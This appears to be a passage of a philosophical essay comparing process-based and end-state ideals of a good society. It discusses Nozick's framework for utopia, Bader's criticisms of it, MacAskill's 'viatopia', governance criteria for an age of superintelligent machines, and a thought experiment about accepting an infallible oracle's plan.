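The islanders voted to keep their constitution after a year of open debate, with a free choice of alternatives and the power to choose again later. They did not have to claim that it was the best possible constitution. Many people would think well of such a society without knowing where it was heading. Some philosophers go further and argue that, because nobody knows which final condition would be best, we should judge a society mainly by how it chooses and revises its course. This isn't necessarily a historical view, because someone could hold it only because good ways of deciding tend to lead to good outcomes.

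### Nozick's imagined worlds

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick started from the idea that a utopia is the best world imaginable for each person who lives there, and he built a model to make this idea more precise.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can create any world you like, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. Everyone you create has the same power, so they can stay in your world or leave for one of their own, whose inhabitants can also leave. Nozick counts a world as a utopia if it is stable, meaning that nobody in it can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they think would last.

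You couldn't make yourself king of a world of servants, because they would leave for the same world without you, where they would be better off. A world is stable only if no group of its members would do better on their own. Nozick also thought that worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers. If one world would gain 10 from your joining and offers you 6, another that would gain as much can offer 7, and the bidding should continue until you get about 10. A world's members could instead agree unanimously on a different rule, such as equal shares, since anyone who objected could leave.

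Nozick added the restriction that you may not imagine people in a way you know guarantees they will most want to live in your world, because you could then fill it with contented slaves.

The definition is also circular, since whether one world is stable depends on whether better ones are. Suppose there are only two possible worlds for Ines and Karl, and they would live together in either. Ines prefers the first and Karl the second. If the second is not stable, the first is, and vice versa, but the definition gives us no way to determine which one is stable. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers the circularity harmless because we can spell out what "stable" means each time it appears, even if we sometimes never finish. But doing so still doesn't determine which of the two worlds is stable. If we drop the requirement that the alternative be stable, neither world is stable, which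 seems right because neither is best for both Ines and Karl.

Bader also explains that this sense of "best" is limited, because people judge by their own standards and judge only a world's institutions, taking their other circumstances as given. A stable world can therefore be miserable if its people are ill or lonely for reasons that no institution could change.

People want different things, so they will have different utopias. Nozick listed many people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and Emma Goldman, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Even people who share the same values may disagree about which matter most.

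### Communities and the cost of leaving

In the real world, people can't create a world by imagining it, but they can form, join and leave communities. Nozick called a society that lets them do this a "framework" for utopia. Communities within this permissive framework can be restrictive. A commune, for example, may require its members to share their income equally and expel anyone who won't.

Bader defines a utopian community, like a utopian world, as one in which no member would rather belong to any other that they think would last. But in the real world people also stay for other reasons, such as the difficulty of moving. Suppose a woman's life in her village is worth 10 to her and life in another village would be worth 14. If moving is as bad for her as losing 3, she will go. If it is as bad as losing 5, she will stay, although she still thinks the other village is better. A village may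 therefore keep all its members for centuries even if every one of them would rather live elsewhere.

Leaving a community often gets harder with time. Nozick recognised that someone who has made friends and put down roots can't easily leave when the community changes its rules. He suggested that people could protect themselves by getting the community to agree, before they join, to compensate them for such changes. They could then use the money to move. This might work for people who choose a community as adults, but not for those born there, who never had a chance to negotiate.

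Force can also keep people in place. In Nozick's terms, an imagined world is an "east-berlin" if some of its inhabitants aren't allowed to leave for another world they can imagine. Bader concludes that a community's stability shows it to be utopian only if moving is no burden and nobody is coerced into staying. To tell whether a community is a utopia, we therefore need to know why people stay, not just that they do.

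Promises are a harder case. Suppose a man signs a contract to stay in a commune for ten years and wants to leave after four. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the commune may hold him to the contract without coercing him. But under Nozick's argument about utopia, he should be free to leave because he no longer thinks the commune is the best place for him. Bader takes this as evidence that the two parts of Nozick's book use different ideas of coercion.

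### Designing a society and filtering many attempts

Nozick had a separate answer for people who think a single kind of society is best for everyone. He thought they were wrong, but argued that they should support the framework anyway, because it would help them find that society.

Nozick compared two methods, design and filtering. Designers work out a description of the best society and then build it. In filtering, people try out many societies and reject those that fail. Nozick asked his readers to imagine cavemen planning the best society for all time. We would laugh at them because they knew so little about what people could become, but our descendants may think the same of us.

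In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by leaving or changing the ones they dislike. As the surviving communities improve, members become harder to please and ideas for new communities get better. People can also retry an idea that failed earlier if conditions have changed, whereas biological evolution can't easily recover a lost mutation.

Suppose any one plan has a 5 per cent chance of producing an excellent society. A single designer will then fail 95 per cent of the time. If 100 communities try different plans, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

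1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

That is a strong argument for experimenting, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can recognise a success, which they may be unable to do if communities survive by hiding the alternatives from their members. Nozick saw this danger and thought children in particular would need some way to learn how others live. The second is that failures stay small. If one community's experiment could destroy the other 99, or if everyone had to adopt the same plan at once, there would be no second attempt to learn from. Decisions about the whole long-term future are often of this kind, so the argument is more a reason to delay them than a guide to making them.

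### An ideal that can change

Critics have often complained that utopias are static. A society that could still improve isn't perfect, and neither is one that leaves itself open to decline. A change that makes things neither better nor worse seems pointless.

Bader thinks Nozick avoids this problem because what is best depends on circumstances, including what people want. A village of 200 may be best governed by a meeting of all its adults. If it grows to 20,000, an elected council may be better. The village can have the best institutions for its circumstances both before and after the change, so the change doesn't imply that it was imperfect before. The ideal stays the same because it is a condition institutions have to meet, not a description of particular institutions.

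Nozick wrote that in his account of utopia "the utopian process is substituted for the utopian end state", but Bader shows that, unlike Nozick's theory of property, the account isn't historical. Its only test is whether people now belong to the communities they prefer, regardless of how they came to belong to them or to have those preferences.

Suppose 90 members of a community think it is the best one possible and 10 would rather live elsewhere. The leaders could make it stable by letting the 10 leave, brainwashing them into wanting to stay, or killing them. The community passes the test of stability in all three cases, because the test applies only to the people who remain and to what they want now. It would also pass if the leaders forced outsiders to join, provided the newcomers later preferred to stay.

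Nozick would certainly condemn the brainwashing and the killings, because they violate people's rights. But he wanted his argument about utopia to stand without his theory of rights, and without that theory he has no objection to them. For property, he could require that every step towards the result be just, but his definition of utopia places no conditions on the steps. So the part of his book where he speaks most warmly of process relies on the kind of test he criticised in his chapter on justice.

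*What is Utopia* (2016) proposes a natural repair, which is to count only preferences that are really people's own. But this brings back the dispute about Ann and Beth, and if Beth's past matters, the test becomes partly historical.

### Three arguments for the minimal state

Nozick claimed that the framework for utopia is the same as a minimal state. Bader finds three arguments for this in his text and thinks none succeeds by itself.

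One of Nozick's arguments is that a minimal state is inspiring because it resembles his model of imagined worlds. It may well inspire people who want everyone to be free to live as they choose, but Bader sees no reason why it should inspire someone who rejects that value, and Nozick can't assume the value without giving up his claim to be neutral between ideals. Many larger states also let people form communities and experiment with ways of living, so the argument doesn't favour a minimal one.

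A better argument is that the minimal state is common ground, because it leaves room for every utopia. A larger state that required all communities to educate girls and boys together, for example, would exclude some people's ideal. If nobody wanted to live in a community that educated them separately, the requirement would do no harm, but it would also have no effect. Bader concludes that in a real utopia no state would do more than a minimal one.

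One objection to the minimal state is that it excludes people who want to force their own ideal on everyone else, whom Nozick called imperialists. Bader defends Nozick by arguing that imperialists can live in a community run exactly as they like, but can't make others join it. Everyone's wishes about their own community can be satisfied at once, whereas imperialists' wishes about other people's communities can be satisfied only if those people are denied theirs. If utopia has to be best for everyone in it, only people's wishes about their own community can count.

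Even so, the argument establishes less than Nozick wanted. It sets an upper limit on the state but no lower one, so a weaker state, or none at all, might do just as well. It doesn't settle who owns what, although protecting property is one of the minimal state's main tasks. As the community of 100 shows, it doesn't even rule out murder. Someone who believes in objective standards for a good society can also reject its reliance on people's preferences.

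The remaining argument is that a minimal state is the best means of getting closer to utopia. Bader replies that this depends on the facts. If many people stay in villages they dislike because they can't afford to move, a state that taxed others to pay their moving costs might help more of them reach the communities they want. If people are too timid to try new ways of living, a state could pay them to experiment. Nozick's framework allows experiments but doesn't require any, and he said that people in it are free to stagnate.

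An argument about means can also justify force. Suppose a remote community of 50 can survive only if its one doctor stays, and she wants to leave. If the aim is for as many people as possible to live in the community they think best, the other 49 should make her stay. Nozick's constraints forbid this, but as Bader says, an argument about how best to reach a goal can't produce constraints on pursuing it. Anyone who defends free choice only because it leads to good results faces the same difficulty.

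### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill openly judges a society by where it is likely to lead. He is one of several writers who think that machines far more capable than people may soon force humanity to make decisions with very long-lasting effects. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can still see the value of a good education, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before choosing a direction.

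MacAskill rejects utopianism because past visions of a perfect society have so often appalled later generations. He also rejects the opposite policy of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. When many huge problems arrive together, people need some way to decide which to solve first. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives figures close to his own view, in which humanity will probably survive this century but the future that follows will be less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If he is right, a society could fix one urgent problem after another and still miss most of the value it could have achieved.

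MacAskill thinks that wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe would help a society whatever it is aiming for. To choose a good direction, he thinks, people should also keep many futures open, reflect on their values and organise their debates so that better arguments tend to win. The society also has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Viatopia could take the form of the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed, in which people in a safe and stable world debate what a good life is.

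Most items on the list concern process, but a society is in viatopia only if it is on track for a near-best future, which MacAskill defines as one with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach. Free debate is on the list because it makes such a future more likely. A society that debated everything freely but was heading for a future with only 40 per cent of that value would not qualify. Nozick's framework has no such requirement, so a society whose people had freely chosen to stagnate could still pass his test.

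The case for keeping options open depends partly on how well people will later choose. Suppose a society could settle permanently for a future worth 70, or wait and decide later. If it waits, it has a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 95 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 20. The average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65, which is less than 70, so it should settle now. If better debate raised the chance of choosing well to 80 per cent, the average would be 80, and it should wait. Someone who valued later generations' freedom for its own sake would have a reason to wait in both cases.

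MacAskill can accept all of this and still think that process matters for its own sake. *Better Futures* sets aside whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process, and it says that we shouldn't always do whatever has the best results. Viatopia is a concept for planning, and people who disagree about whether a great future requires such a process can still use it.

### What a good process needs when everything is changing

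Bostrom and colleagues also look for standards that people with different ideals could accept. They ask how the arrival of superintelligent machines should change what people want from government, whatever they wanted before. However much you value economic equality today, for example, new circumstances might give you reason to value it more, or to worry about a different kind of inequality. They compare this approach to a vector field, a diagram in which an arrow at every point shows which way to move from there.

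Some of the criteria concern outcomes, such as safety and compensation for risk. Three others concern how people decide on the future, and each is meant to address a particular difficulty.

Leaders should be able to think from first principles, act wisely and understand the technology. The changes could be so large that familiar assumptions and institutions no longer fit, and leaders might have to answer deep philosophical or religious questions. Bostrom and colleagues define wisdom as reliably getting the most important things roughly right, which includes being willing to abandon a mistaken plan. Leaders who had to take all technical advice on trust would struggle when experts disagreed.

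Events could move much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties, so governments should be able either to act quickly and decisively or to slow events down until ordinary decision-making can keep up. The second option is easy to overlook, and it makes the criterion far more compatible with public debate.

Finally, rules and principles should be able to adapt. If someone built a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, consent would no longer show that a deal was acceptable, and people might need their own AI adviser before their agreement counted. The case for voting could change too. Voting gives governments information and helps ensure that they consider everyone's interests, but a sufficiently capable machine might do both better without it. People might still value taking part for its own sake. Or, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, this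 might come to seem "quaint and perverse" once it was clear that their participation only made decisions worse.

A process could meet these criteria, and so be competent, without being legitimate. An unelected council of brilliant people, for example, could be wise, quick and adaptable. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that such a council would be acceptable. They say their list is incomplete, and that some existing principles may need more protection than before. But they justify the criteria mostly as ways to avoid mistakes, so we can't use the list to judge whether a council that never made mistakes would still be missing anything.

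### The oracle's offer

We can test whether someone values a process only as a means by imagining that it is no longer needed. Suppose an oracle that is never wrong identifies the best final condition for the islands and offers to bring it about at once, without hurting anyone. Someone who values debate, experiment and voting only because they help people find and reach a good future should accept, since the oracle does both. Someone who also values these processes for their own sake has a reason to refuse, though other reasons may outweigh it.

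We learn very little from a refusal unless the oracle is perfectly reliable. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time, the best condition would add 10 to the value of the future, and a mistake would permanently subtract 2,000. Accepting has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about −10, so anyone who cares only about results should refuse. Most people who would turn down a real machine's plan for humanity probably have this sort of reason, which is a very good one.

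We also have to say which part of the process people value. They may want nobody to impose a future on them, or they may want to work out for themselves where to go. These reasons can support different choices if we change the offer.

| What the oracle does | Values process only as a means | Values consent for its own sake | Values working it out for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the best condition without asking | Accept | Reason to refuse | Reason to refuse |
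| Installs it after everyone freely agrees | Accept | No reason to refuse | Reason to refuse |
| Only answers questions people put to it | Accept, but would prefer installation | No reason to refuse | Reason to limit the questions |

### The case for accepting

Refusing has a cost, and most of the people who bear it may not share the refuser's ideals. Suppose there are 100,000 islanders whose lives are worth 6 units of welfare a year, and the best condition would raise this to 9. If they could find it themselves in 200 years, waiting would cost

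100,000 × 200 × 3 = 60 million units,

which is as much welfare as 6.7 million years of life at the new level. Some of that loss would fall on children who die of diseases the oracle could have ended. It would be hard to tell their parents that the islanders needed more time to discover the cure by themselves.

The islanders might also never get there, because they could choose badly, fight a war or settle permanently for something worse. The usual arguments for an open process give them no reason to take that risk. Nozick's cavemen shouldn't plan the perfect society, because they know too little, but the oracle knows everything relevant. Similarly, lost travellers climb to higher ground to see where they are, which they don't need to do once they have an accurate map.

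Someone who favors accepting can also point out that the best final condition will contain whatever is really valuable about deciding things. If people live better when they govern themselves, the oracle will install a democracy. If they need hard problems and the chance to fail, it will leave them plenty of both. It may install something like Nozick's framework, with many communities and complete freedom to move between them. The islanders give up only one decision, which they would have made no better than the oracle.

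### The case for refusing

Nozick imagined a "result machine" that is very close to the oracle. It produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. His better-known experience machine gives people any experiences they want while they float in a tank, but someone who uses the result machine doesn't live in an illusion. Nozick still found such machines disturbing, because they live our lives for us. The oracle would do the same for a whole society when that society made its most important choice.

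Another of Nozick's examples suggests what would be missing. Imagine people who forget each night everything that happened the day before. By chance, one of them carries on every morning where he left off, so his days fit a plan that someone with a memory might have chosen. Nozick thought his life would parallel the planned life without being the same sort of life, because nobody would be guiding it. Similarly, the islanders could end up with exactly the institutions they would have chosen after 200 years of argument, without having chosen them.

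The oracle ranked only final conditions. It can give people thousands of decisions to make after the change, but it can't make it true that they decided on the change, because that depends on how the change came about. So the usual end-state reply, that the best condition would already include anything valuable, doesn't work here.

An end-state theorist could also reply that working out a common future may be good for the people who do it. But as with the harvest on the islands, we can suppose that the oracle gives them some other benefit that is just as good. If refusing the offer still seems reasonable, the reason isn't their welfare. The case for refusing then seems much weaker to me, at least where everyone has agreed to accept, because a society that unanimously takes good advice has made its own choice, even if it did not do all the thinking.

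Refusal is much easier to defend when nobody has asked the islanders. If the oracle uses an objective standard of "best", the islanders may hate the result. Bader suggests requiring that the members of a utopia also recognise it as best, since it is supposed to be the best society for them. But if the islanders don't recognise it now, the oracle can meet that requirement at once only by changing their minds for them, much as Beth's dean did. If the oracle instead uses the islanders' own present standards, it gives each of them what they would have picked. That is better, but the oracle is still acting like the neighbour who took the bicycle a day before its owner meant to give it to him.

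A compromise is to let the oracle explain its plan and give the islanders a month to vote. They would lose only 25,000 units through the delay, compared with 60 million if they found the answer unaided. But suppose 60 per cent vote against the plan, although the oracle has truthfully told them that every islander would be better off. An official who could still accept the offer on their behalf, and who values voting only as a way of reaching good results, should ignore the vote. An official who values consent for its own sake has a reason to respect it, but would have to explain that decision to the 40,000 islanders who voted in favour.
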